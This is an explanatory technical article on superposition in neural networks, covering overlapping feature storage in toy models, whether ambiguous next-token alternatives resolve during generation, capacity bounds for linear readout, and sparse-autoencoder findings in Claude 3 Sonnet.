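# Superposition in neural networks and whether ambiguous internal states resolve during generation

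## What does superposition mean in a neural network, and what would count as resolving it?

In neural network research, superposition means storing more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A layer holds its information as a vector, a list of numbers, and the length of that list is its number of dimensions. Each feature is stored as a direction in the space of these vectors. A space has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, so if a layer stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made this usage standard.

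Researchers who study how language models reason use "superposition" differently, to mean a single internal state that encodes several competing candidates, such as two readings of a word or two possible next steps in a proof. *The Illusion of Superposition* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) defines it as a state at some position that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations.

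When a model answers, competing candidates may narrow to one completely, partly or not at all, depending on the model and on what one measures. Overlapping features do not resolve in this way, though confusing them with competing candidates can make it seem that they do.

### From text to a probability for each next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines tokens as words or parts of words, and in English they mostly coincide with words. Each token has an integer identifier, but identifiers with close values don't have close meanings. Svozil (2025) points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that identifier 7193 is no closer in meaning to 7194 than to 20. The model uses the identifier only to look up a row in a learned table. That row is the token's embedding,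 and every occurrence of "bank" starts from the same one.

Most large language models are transformers, which keep a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the two parts of a layer. The attention part adds a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions to the vector at each position, so "river" can change the vector at a later "bank". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part applies a nonlinear function to each position separately and adds the result. Because both parts only add to the stream, at any depth it is the embedding plus the sum of all layer outputs so far, although a layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands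 in large ones.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One run from embeddings to probabilities is a forward pass.

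To write text, a program has to pick a token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after the prefix "So long and thanks for", the model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". In sampling, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next one. After "all", the probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". Repeating this cycle is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing a random number.

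Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured here in bits. Four equally likely words have an entropy of 2 bits, and a word with probability 1 has an entropy of 0. If we treat the four listed words as the whole vocabulary, the distribution after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and the one after "So long and thanks for all" has 1.02. Many papers use the natural logarithm and report entropy in nats, which would make these values 1.21 and 0.71. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the sampling temperature as a way to control entropy. The program divides the logits by this number before applying the softmax.

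### French legal text and the word "bank"

A model processing a contract written in French can use both the language and the type of document. Suppose it represents French with a direction $u$ and legal text with a direction $v$, both of length 1. These directions overlap slightly because the same space also represents thousands of other features. Let their inner product, the cosine of the angle between them, be 0.1. The contract's state contains $u + v$, so a later layer that measures French by taking the inner product with $u$ gets 1.1 instead of 1. For a contract in English, the state contains only $v$, and the same measurement gives 0.1 instead of 0, a false signal called interference.

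Interference is a reading error, and a network can tolerate it if the errors stay small or a nonlinear step filters them out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. This definition doesn't involve choosing between features. If a document is both French and legal text, a network that "resolved" the overlap by dropping one of those features would lose a true fact about the document.

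In "She walked to the bank", by contrast, "bank" may mean the side of a river or a lender, and the writer presumably meant only one. A state that encodes both readings holds two claims that cannot both be right, and later computation may settle which one is. But if the text goes on to describe the weather, no later word depends on the answer, and the model can finish the story without ever favouring a reading.

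In a left-to-right language model, attention at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. In "The bank was steep", the vector at "bank" therefore can't include information from "steep", and later words don't change it. Any shift towards the riverbank meaning has to happen at later positions, where attention can combine "steep" with whatever the vector at "bank" contains.

When the clue comes before "bank", the vector at "bank" can already reflect it. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" in Phi-2, a small language model, by subtracting one internal readout from the other at the word "bank". The steep context gave "slopes", "erosion" and "steep", and the closed context gave "doors", "branch" and "closed". Each adjective appears in its own list, so part of the difference may come from the adjective itself and not from the meaning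 of "bank". The subtraction also shows only how the two contexts differ, not whether either meaning of "bank" has disappeared.

*ICA Lens* (2026) gives a less clear picture of the same word. It splits a model's internal vectors into statistically independent components, and applies this method to four uses of "bank" in one paragraph passed through GPT-2 Small. At layer 8, the five largest components for the first use of "bank" in the river sense include one for water and one for finance. The components are ranked by absolute size, so the finance component could be pointing away from finance. Its place on the list therefore doesn't establish whether the financial meaning is still a possible reading.

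Another kind of blend combines a word's senses across a whole corpus rather than reflecting uncertainty about a particular sentence. Svozil cites work by Arora and collaborators on older, static embeddings, which assign each word one vector wherever it occurs. In their model, the vector for "bank" is approximately an average of its sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense appears in the training text. Because the vector is the same in every sentence, it carries no information about which kind of bank a given sentence refers to.

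A model's state can be a sum of two directions, $au + bv$, both when a text is French and legal and when the word "bank" could mean a riverbank or a lender. The sum alone doesn't show whether both features apply or are competing alternatives. That depends on what the directions represent and how later layers use them. Overlapping storage and competing alternatives can also occur together, since the directions for the river and lender readings may overlap with each other and with those for many unrelated features. From here on, *feature superposition* means the overlapping storage of features, and *superposition of alternatives* means the presence of competing candidates.

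### How far the quantum comparison goes

Both usages take the word "superposition" from physics, and talk of "collapse" extends the analogy to measurement. In quantum mechanics, a system's state can be a superposition of several outcomes, and a measurement yields one of them at random. Svozil, a theoretical physicist at TU Wien, compares quantum mechanics with neural networks in detail and finds only a limited geometric similarity, in that both use vectors and inner products.

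A quantum state assigns each measurement outcome an amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude is the probability of that outcome (the Born rule). Amplitudes also have relative phases, which can change the probabilities of later measurements even when they don't affect the present ones. An ordinary transformer has real-valued vectors and no Born rule, and Svozil concludes that the way context shifts the vector for "bank" "is not quantum collapse". To show what is missing, he constructs a version of attention with complex amplitudes and a Born-rule readout, and he states explicitly that ordinary transformers do not compute these.

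Even the vocabulary shared with quantum mechanics is misleading. Quantum interference depends on phase, whereas interference between features is the 0.1 in the contract example. Perpendicular quantum states represent mutually exclusive outcomes, but properties with perpendicular feature directions can both be true, and a linear readout can measure them without confusing them.

Reading a neural network's internal vectors does not disturb them, whereas measuring a quantum system generally changes its state. A forward pass is deterministic, so the same weights and tokens give the same vectors, up to rounding. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on the advantages of studying artificial networks over brains, notes that recordings have no noise and that a researcher can record again from the same, unchanged neurons. Randomness enters only at sampling, from a random number generator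 outside the network. Drawing a thousand tokens from the distribution after "So long and thanks for" would not change the vector that produced it. When a machine learning paper reports that a superposition "collapsed", the claim is usually that some distribution became narrower, and checking it requires identifying which distribution, and where.

### Where commitment could happen

Commitment here means the point after which one alternative determines what the model does and the others no longer affect it. A losing alternative can lose its effect in more than one way. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) shows two of them in specially built models that represent each word by several sense vectors with adjustable weights. In the version that allows negative weights, going from a river context to a financial one raised the finance sense of "bank" from +0.33 to +0.46 and lowered the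 river sense from −0.10 to −0.50. In the version without negative weights, the finance sense rose from +0.09 to +0.36, while the river sense hardly moved, from +0.07 to +0.06. The first model cancels the river sense, while the second leaves it in place and outweighs it. On these figures, the finance sense had the larger weight even in the river context in both models, so neither switched from one dominant sense to the other. An ordinary transformer might use either mechanism, and a test only for whether the losing alternative disappears would miss cases where it is outweighed.

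Commitment could come at three places in generation, and each calls for its own measurement.

Ambiguity might resolve across layers, with several alternatives present in the early layers and only one left by the last. Researchers usually test this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate state. The model's final prediction is $\mathrm{softmax}(Uh^{(L)})$, where $U$ is the unembedding matrix and $h^{(L)}$ is the last layer's vector. The logit lens computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Uh^{(\ell)})$ for an earlier layer $\ell$. Plotting the entropy of the result at each layer shows whether the probability concentrates on fewer candidates in later layers.

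A falling entropy curve suggests that an ambiguity is resolving but doesn't prove it, because next-token entropy can be low while the meaning is still unresolved. After "She walked to the bank", a model may put nearly all its probability on a full stop while both meanings of "bank" remain possible. Entropy can also be high for reasons unrelated to meaning. In experiments with a reasoning model, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that spread-out predictions mostly reflected competition between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than between rival answers. To track the readings themselves, a researcher needs a probe, a small classifier trained to recover "river" or "lender" from the model's internal vector.

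The other gap is causal, because a probe can recover information that the model never uses, as Svozil notes. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels of strength. A claim at the weak end requires only that some decoder can detect the feature in the internal vector, while one near the strong end requires that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the pathway the claim names. A claim that the model has committed to one reading needs the strong kind of evidence. If removing or strengthening the losing reading after layer 20 leaves the output unchanged, that reading had stopped mattering by then, at least for that output.

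Sampling can resolve an ambiguity that the network's layers leave open. If the last layer gives two rival answers a probability of 0.5 each, the random draw chooses between them. The test is to keep the text fixed and sample many times. If the answers split about evenly, sampling made the choice. If one answer has probability 0.99, the choice was almost settled before the draw. Greedy decoding would return the same token every time in both cases, so its consistency is not evidence that the model's state favoured one answer by much.

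Sampling a token can also leave the ambiguity unresolved. It fixes only that token, which may be a word like "the" that fits either meaning of "bank". The next forward pass can still use attention to read whatever the internal vectors at earlier positions encode about either meaning.

Ambiguity can resolve over later tokens because a model conditions on its own output, so each token it adds can narrow what follows. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. Similarly, an ambiguous story could allow more than one reading for several sentences, until a word rules one out.

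To find that word, a researcher can cut the generated text after each token, sample many continuations from each cut, and record which reading each continuation ends with. If 60 of 100 continuations end with a river and 40 with a lender, the entropy over endings is 0.97 bits. If the split after the next word, "muddy", is 99 to 1, the entropy has dropped to 0.08 bits and "muddy" is the leading candidate. The researcher can then replace "muddy" with "marble" and sample again to test whether "muddy" settled the reading or only reflected a choice that the earlier state had already made likely.

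All of this concerns what happens *naturally*, meaning without special training or intervention. The model has learned to predict text in the ordinary way, it receives ordinary tokens, and a standard decoding method picks the next one. Researchers can still test such a model by probing it, or by altering a vector to see what depends on it, but creating the blend themselves or training the model to form it doesn't count as natural. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues distinguish these two cases. In *forced* superposition, the experimenter feeds the model an average of several token embeddings in place of a single token. In *learned* superposition, the model forms the blend itself because it was trained on a task that rewards exploring several paths at once. Both kinds of experiment can show what blends a network is able to hold, but an ordinary model answering an ordinary question may never form one.

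## How can a network store more features than it has dimensions?

A network can store more features than it has dimensions if most of them are absent most of the time and a nonlinear step filters out the interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy model, a network small enough for them to inspect every weight. They used synthetic data, so they knew exactly which features each input contained.

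### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature is active when its number isn't zero. The network has to pass this list through a layer of only $m$ dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so $h$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its value. Multiplying by $W^T$ takes the inner product of $h$ with every direction, as in the French contract example. The bias $b$ adds a fixed number to each result, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns anything below zero into zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make this error small:

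$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ adds to the loss. It models how some features help a real network's predictions more than others.

Without the ReLU, this network does best by giving each of the $m$ most important features its own dimension and discarding the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, training gives the same result if features are always active. In a ReLU network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, extra features began to share dimensions as features became rarer, starting with the less important ones. At high sparsity, every feature overlapped with others.

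An even smaller network, with five features and two dimensions, stored more features as they became sparser. With dense features, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

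Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored in opposite directions. The features are independent, and each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. One has direction +1 and the other −1, so the hidden state is a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The network reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first is active, $h$ is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, $h$ is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. If both are active, they cancel, so $h$ is 0, as it is when neither is active, and both readings are incorrectly 0.

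That failure has probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error over both features is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 with overlap and 0.05 with a dropped feature. Overlap has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. This comparison slightly favors overlap, because a network that outputs the dropped feature's average instead of 0 has an error of only $p(1-p)$, which lowers the threshold to one third.

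A linear reader, which can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another, does much worse. Half of the variance of $h$ comes from each feature, and no rescaling can separate the two halves:

$$\mathrm{corr}(f_1, h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_1)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f_1)\cdot 2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_1)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A linear reader therefore leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however sparse the features are. The ReLU reader leaves a fraction $p/(1-p)$ unexplained, which is about 5% at $p = 0.05$ and shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer. As a result, a linear probe can score badly on a feature that the network stores and can read almost perfectly.

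### Five features in a pentagon

The features A to E, in order around the pentagon, have directions of length 1. Each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two, giving overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative false signals on its own, but removing the positive ones requires a bias. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the false signal from a neighbour at full strength, but it also reduces the true signal by 0.31.

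| Active, at value 1 | Inner products with A, B, C, D, E | After the bias and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the only error is that its value comes out as 0.69 instead of 1. The trained networks compensated by lengthening the directions. But this can't correct every value at once, because the bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong signals, which reduces a feature active at 0.3 to 0.

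When neighbouring features A and B are both active, each adds 0.31 to the other's reading, which exactly offsets the amount the bias subtracts. When A and C are both active, they nearly cancel, so both vanish from the output and B, which is inactive, appears at 0.31. The arrangement works only if pairs like A and C are rarely active together.

### Why some features share a dimension and others are left out

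Elhage and colleagues explain the trade-off by writing out the error for inputs with a single active feature of value 1:

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The first sum, called feature benefit, falls when the network represents a feature well. The second sum measures interference, and negative overlaps add nothing to it. Without the ReLU, the second sum contains the plain squares $(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$, so positive and negative overlaps of the same size increase the loss equally, and the feature benefit never outweighs that increase.

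This formula covers only inputs with one active feature, which are the common case when features are sparse. If 20 features are each active 1% of the time, about 91% of the inputs with any active features have exactly one. If each is active 10% of the time, the figure falls to 31%, and collisions like the one between A and C start to cause most of the error.

Importance matters because dropping a more important feature causes a larger loss. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, suppose the first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. Dropping the second gives a loss of $Ip$, dropping the first gives $p$, and storing them as an opposite pair gives $(1+I)p^2$. At $p = 0.2$, the pair has the lowest loss when $I$ is between 0.25 and 4. Below 0.25 it is better to drop the second feature, and above 4 the first.

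The best solution changes abruptly at these boundaries. As $I$ passes 0.25, the loss of one arrangement rises above that of another, and the second becomes the best solution. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change in physics, as when water freezes. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, discarded the worst of each ten and averaged the rest. The resulting map had the same three regions, with sharp borders. A similar map for three features in two dimensions also had sharp borders.

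The exact borders depend on the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replicated the maps and found that they look quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the smallest case exactly, without the bias, and found an outcome that the original analysis had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best network can point them in the same direction and store something like their sum, which isn't enough to determine which one is present. Shi and colleagues also review a related model by Scherlis and collaborators, in which sharing helps only for features of intermediate importance, and only if their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Rare features usually have such tails, so sparsity still matters in this model, but as one way to meet a more general condition.

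### The shapes that features form

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, the directions settle into a few regular shapes. To find them, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and computed for each feature what fraction of a dimension it gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$, and a feature in an opposite pair has 1/2. In the pentagon the sum is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. Over a wide range of sparsities, the fractions clustered at a few values: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (twisted cubes). A 30-dimensional layer holds many of these small shapes, each in its own subspace at right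 angles to the others, so features in different shapes don't interfere.

There is little reason to expect neat polyhedra inside a language model. The shapes come from identical, independent features, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes are partly specific to the toy model. When they made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer than the others, the pentagon first stretched. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the model dropped it, and the other four abruptly rearranged into two opposite pairs. In Scherlis's model, features tend to share one large block instead of forming small polyhedra.

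Which features occur together matters more for language. Features that are always active together tended to get directions at right angles or, if there was no room for that, side by side. Features that never occur together tended to get opposite directions, which makes sense because an opposite pair fails only when both features are active.

This is a problem for superposition of alternatives, because features stored as opposites cancel when both are equally active. Suppose a network had learned that "riverbank" and "lender" never apply to the same word, and had stored them as +1 and −1 in one dimension. A state giving each reading half its strength would be $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, the same as a state with neither reading, so the network couldn't represent the ambiguity in that dimension. The toy experiments don't show that language models store word senses this way, but features that exclude one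 another are the easiest to pack together.

Overlap also makes the network vulnerable to attack. Small changes to many inputs can add up, through their overlaps, to a large error in one reading. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of this vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition.

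### Near-orthogonal directions in large layers

The pentagon works despite large overlaps because the ReLU removes the negative ones and collisions are rare. Large layers have the further advantage that high-dimensional spaces have room for enormous numbers of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

Two random directions in a space of $m$ dimensions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, with either sign. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016. If we picked a million random directions in that space, the largest overlap among all half a trillion pairs would be roughly 0.11. For any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. There is also a floor, called the Welch bound: $n$ directions of length 1 can't all have overlaps smaller than

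$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.016, so even in the best possible arrangement, some pair must overlap as much as two random directions typically do.

But small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee correct readings, because interference from several active features adds up. Suppose 20 features are active at full strength. If each contributed a false signal of 0.11 with the same sign, the total would be 2.2, more than twice the true signal of 1. With overlaps of typical size and random signs, most of the interference cancels and the total is around $0.016 \times \sqrt{20}$, or 0.07. The number of features a layer can store therefore depends on whether all readings must be correct or only nearly all of them.

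### How many features fit, and for which reader

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a linear probe, a fixed vector whose inner product with the hidden state recovers the feature's value. The next layer needs linear accessibility to pick up a feature in one step, because every layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix.

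In their setting, at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and each reading must be accurate to within a fixed error $\epsilon$ for every possible combination. They prove that a width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough for a linear reader, and that every linear reader needs a width of at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$. The required width grows almost as the square of $k$ but only logarithmically with $n$, so for a fixed $k$ a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its width.

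A rough argument shows where the square comes from. If $k$ false signals might all have the same sign, each must stay below $\epsilon/k$. Overlaps are about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ has to be about $k^2/\epsilon^2$. This argument doesn't rule out a better arrangement, which is why the lower bound matters. The bound holds even if the features are read with different vectors from the ones that store them.

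Separate reading vectors help when there are few features. In the contract example, where $u$ stood for French and $v$ for legal text, the vector $(u - 0.1v)/0.99$ has an inner product of 1 with $u$ and 0 with $v$, so it gives the exact value for French. The interference in that example therefore came from the choice of reading vector. But when thousands of other features share the space, no vector can be at right angles to all their directions.

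Sparse optimisation needs less width. A reader of this kind doesn't take inner products one at a time. It searches for the whole list of feature values that reproduces the hidden state and has the smallest sum of absolute values. This method comes from compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that reconstructs a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. With suitable directions, and random ones will do, it recovers every combination of $k$ active features exactly from a width of order

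$$k \log\frac{n}{k}$$

That is linear in $k$ instead of nearly quadratic. The search takes far more computation than one layer can perform. Garg and colleagues also show that the near-quadratic bound still holds when a linear probe has a bias and an activation function. The opposite pair is not a counterexample, even though a ReLU made it readable earlier, because a guarantee for every combination has to include the case where both features are active, and the ReLU reader fails there.

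Networks don't need such a strict guarantee. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if the directions are random, a width of order $k \log n$ is enough for a linear reader to succeed with high probability on one given set of active features. With a million features, 20 of them active, no noise, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width of about 3,100. For a guarantee over all combinations, the rough argument above, with random directions, gives about 100,000.

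In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, an approximation based on the same reasoning matched the observed failure rates well when failures were rare. This reasoning assumes that the features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together. In a trained network they are related, as the toy models show, and that could make typical interference weaker or stronger than it would be with random directions.

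The number of features a network can store grows exponentially with its width if a text expresses about the same number of concepts however many the network can represent, which seems plausible for language up to a point. But Elhage and colleagues point out that in their model each feature is active with a fixed probability, so adding features raises the number active at once. The possible number of features then grows only in proportion to the width, though the multiple can be large if features are very rare.

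### What happens when the layer is too narrow

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same toy model under conditions closer to those of a large network, with 10,000 features of which 50 were active on average. All features were equally important and, in the main experiment, equally frequent. A network with a narrow layer still split them into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost no length. As the layer became wider, the first group grew, until at a critical width it included every feature. They call these regimes partial and full representation.

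Features overlapped in both. At every width they tested, the layer represented more features than it had dimensions, and they show why this happens when features are rare and independent. Placing a new feature opposite an existing one reduces error in proportion to how often the new feature occurs, and adds error only when the two occur together, which is much rarer. So a narrow layer both drops some features and overlaps the ones it keeps.

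Their approximate theory puts the critical width at the order of

$$\bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of active features. Apart from a constant factor this is about 265 dimensions for their example, and it has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound. The agreement is surprising, because the toy network has only one linear map and a ReLU. But training minimises the average error, which tolerates occasional bad readings, whereas compressed sensing promises exact recovery every time.

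The critical width comes from balancing the error from dropping a feature, which doesn't depend on the width, against the error from interference, which falls as the width grows. Well below the critical width, most of the error comes from dropped features, so the error grows in proportion to the number of active features and extra width helps little. Above it, nearly all the error comes from interference, so doubling the width halves the error and doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it.

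The fraction of features represented rises smoothly up to the critical width. This is consistent with the sharp borders that Elhage and colleagues found, because each feature is still either represented or not.

When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones got directions first. They also got more room, which reduced interference. The layer then had to be wider to represent every feature, because the rarest came last, but the total error was lower. If language models behave similarly, they should represent common concepts cleanly, rarer ones with more interference, and the rarest perhaps not at all. However, the theory assumes that features are mostly independent and differ only moderately in frequency, and language doesn't fit either assumption well.

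### Superposition is not the same as polysemantic neurons

Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer that applies an activation function to each coordinate separately, such as the hidden layer of an MLP. When a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. In a toy model with 10 features and 5 neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that neurons responded to one feature each when features were common, but responded to several as features became rarer.

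A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. If two features are stored along one neuron each and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back separates them perfectly. This is polysemanticity without superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special role, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and get the same model, so a coordinate that responds to several features there is not evidence of superposition.

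Mixed neurons can also come from the computation itself. A network can multiply two numbers by using $xy = \frac{1}{4}\big((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big)$, and neurons that help compute $(x+y)^2$ will respond to both $x$ and $y$ even though there are only two quantities to store. Mixed neurons can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and collaborators on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes assigned two features to the same neuron, and training that encouraged sparse activity kept them there.

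To show that a network uses superposition, researchers have to find more features that can be read back from a layer than the layer has dimensions. Finding neurons with several meanings isn't enough. Counting features is easy in a toy model, where the experimenter chose them. In a language model, nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from the activations. One way is to use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them.

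## Do trained language models store features this way?

Researchers have extracted millions of directions from language models whose layers have at most tens of thousands of dimensions, and many of these directions have a clear meaning. This is what we would expect if the models store features in superposition. But the extraction method can also produce directions that look meaningful even though the network doesn't use them, so the dispute is mostly about whether the extracted directions are the network's own features.

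### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer. It takes an activation $x$ from the language model, such as the residual stream vector at one token, and tries to output the same vector. Its hidden units are called latents, and most of them are zero on any given input. The encoder sets the value of each latent, and the decoder adds up one direction per latent:

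$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the autoencoder's estimate of a feature direction, $w_i$ is the vector used to detect that feature, and $b_i$ and $c$ are biases. For the French contract, an ideal autoencoder would activate one latent with direction $u$ and another with direction $v$, and leave the rest at zero. The latents are only estimates of the network's own features, although many papers call them "features".

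Training needs no labels. It adjusts the encoder and decoder on activations from a large amount of text to make this loss small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the values small and the directions long. Without any penalty, an autoencoder with two latents per dimension could copy every activation perfectly by using one latent for the positive half of each coordinate and one for the negative half, and we would learn nothing about the network from those directions.

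Principal component analysis and similar older methods return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so they can't reveal superposition. An autoencoder can return any number of directions, but the researcher chooses that number, so a large number isn't evidence of superposition by itself. The evidence is that far more latents than dimensions have distinct meanings, and that altering them changes the network's behaviour in ways that match those meanings.

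### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Anthropic hasn't published the width of Sonnet's residual stream, but even if it had tens of thousands of dimensions, there would be more than a hundred latents in use per dimension.

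One latent in the largest autoencoder was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Another latent was active on errors in code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose. Forcing this latent up made Sonnet produce an error message for correct code, and forcing it below zero made Sonnet predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. A third latent was active on functions that add numbers, and forcing it on made Sonnet answer 3 for a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

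These examples were hand-picked, so the researchers also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe each one and then predict from the description where it would be active. The predictions were much better for the latents. The autoencoder also did more than rediscover neurons, since for 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3.

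The list was far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had one depended mostly on how often the training text mentioned it. Templeton and colleagues estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with about a billion live latents. Guo and colleagues found a similar bias toward frequent features in the toy network, but the bias in the Sonnet results could come from the autoencoder instead of Sonnet.

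### What a successful test can prove

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims, which help to sort these results. The table uses short names for their definitions and applies the definitions to the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Claim | What it would mean for the Golden Gate Bridge |
|---|---|
| Represented | Some decoder can predict from the activation, better than without it, whether the text concerns the bridge |
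| Accessible | A stated type of decoder, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy |
| Identified | The method has found the direction that the network itself uses for the bridge |
| Substitutable | The model behaves the same when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Causal | Changing the feature changes the output through the pathway the researcher proposes |
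| Explanatory | An account in terms of features predicts the results of new interventions |

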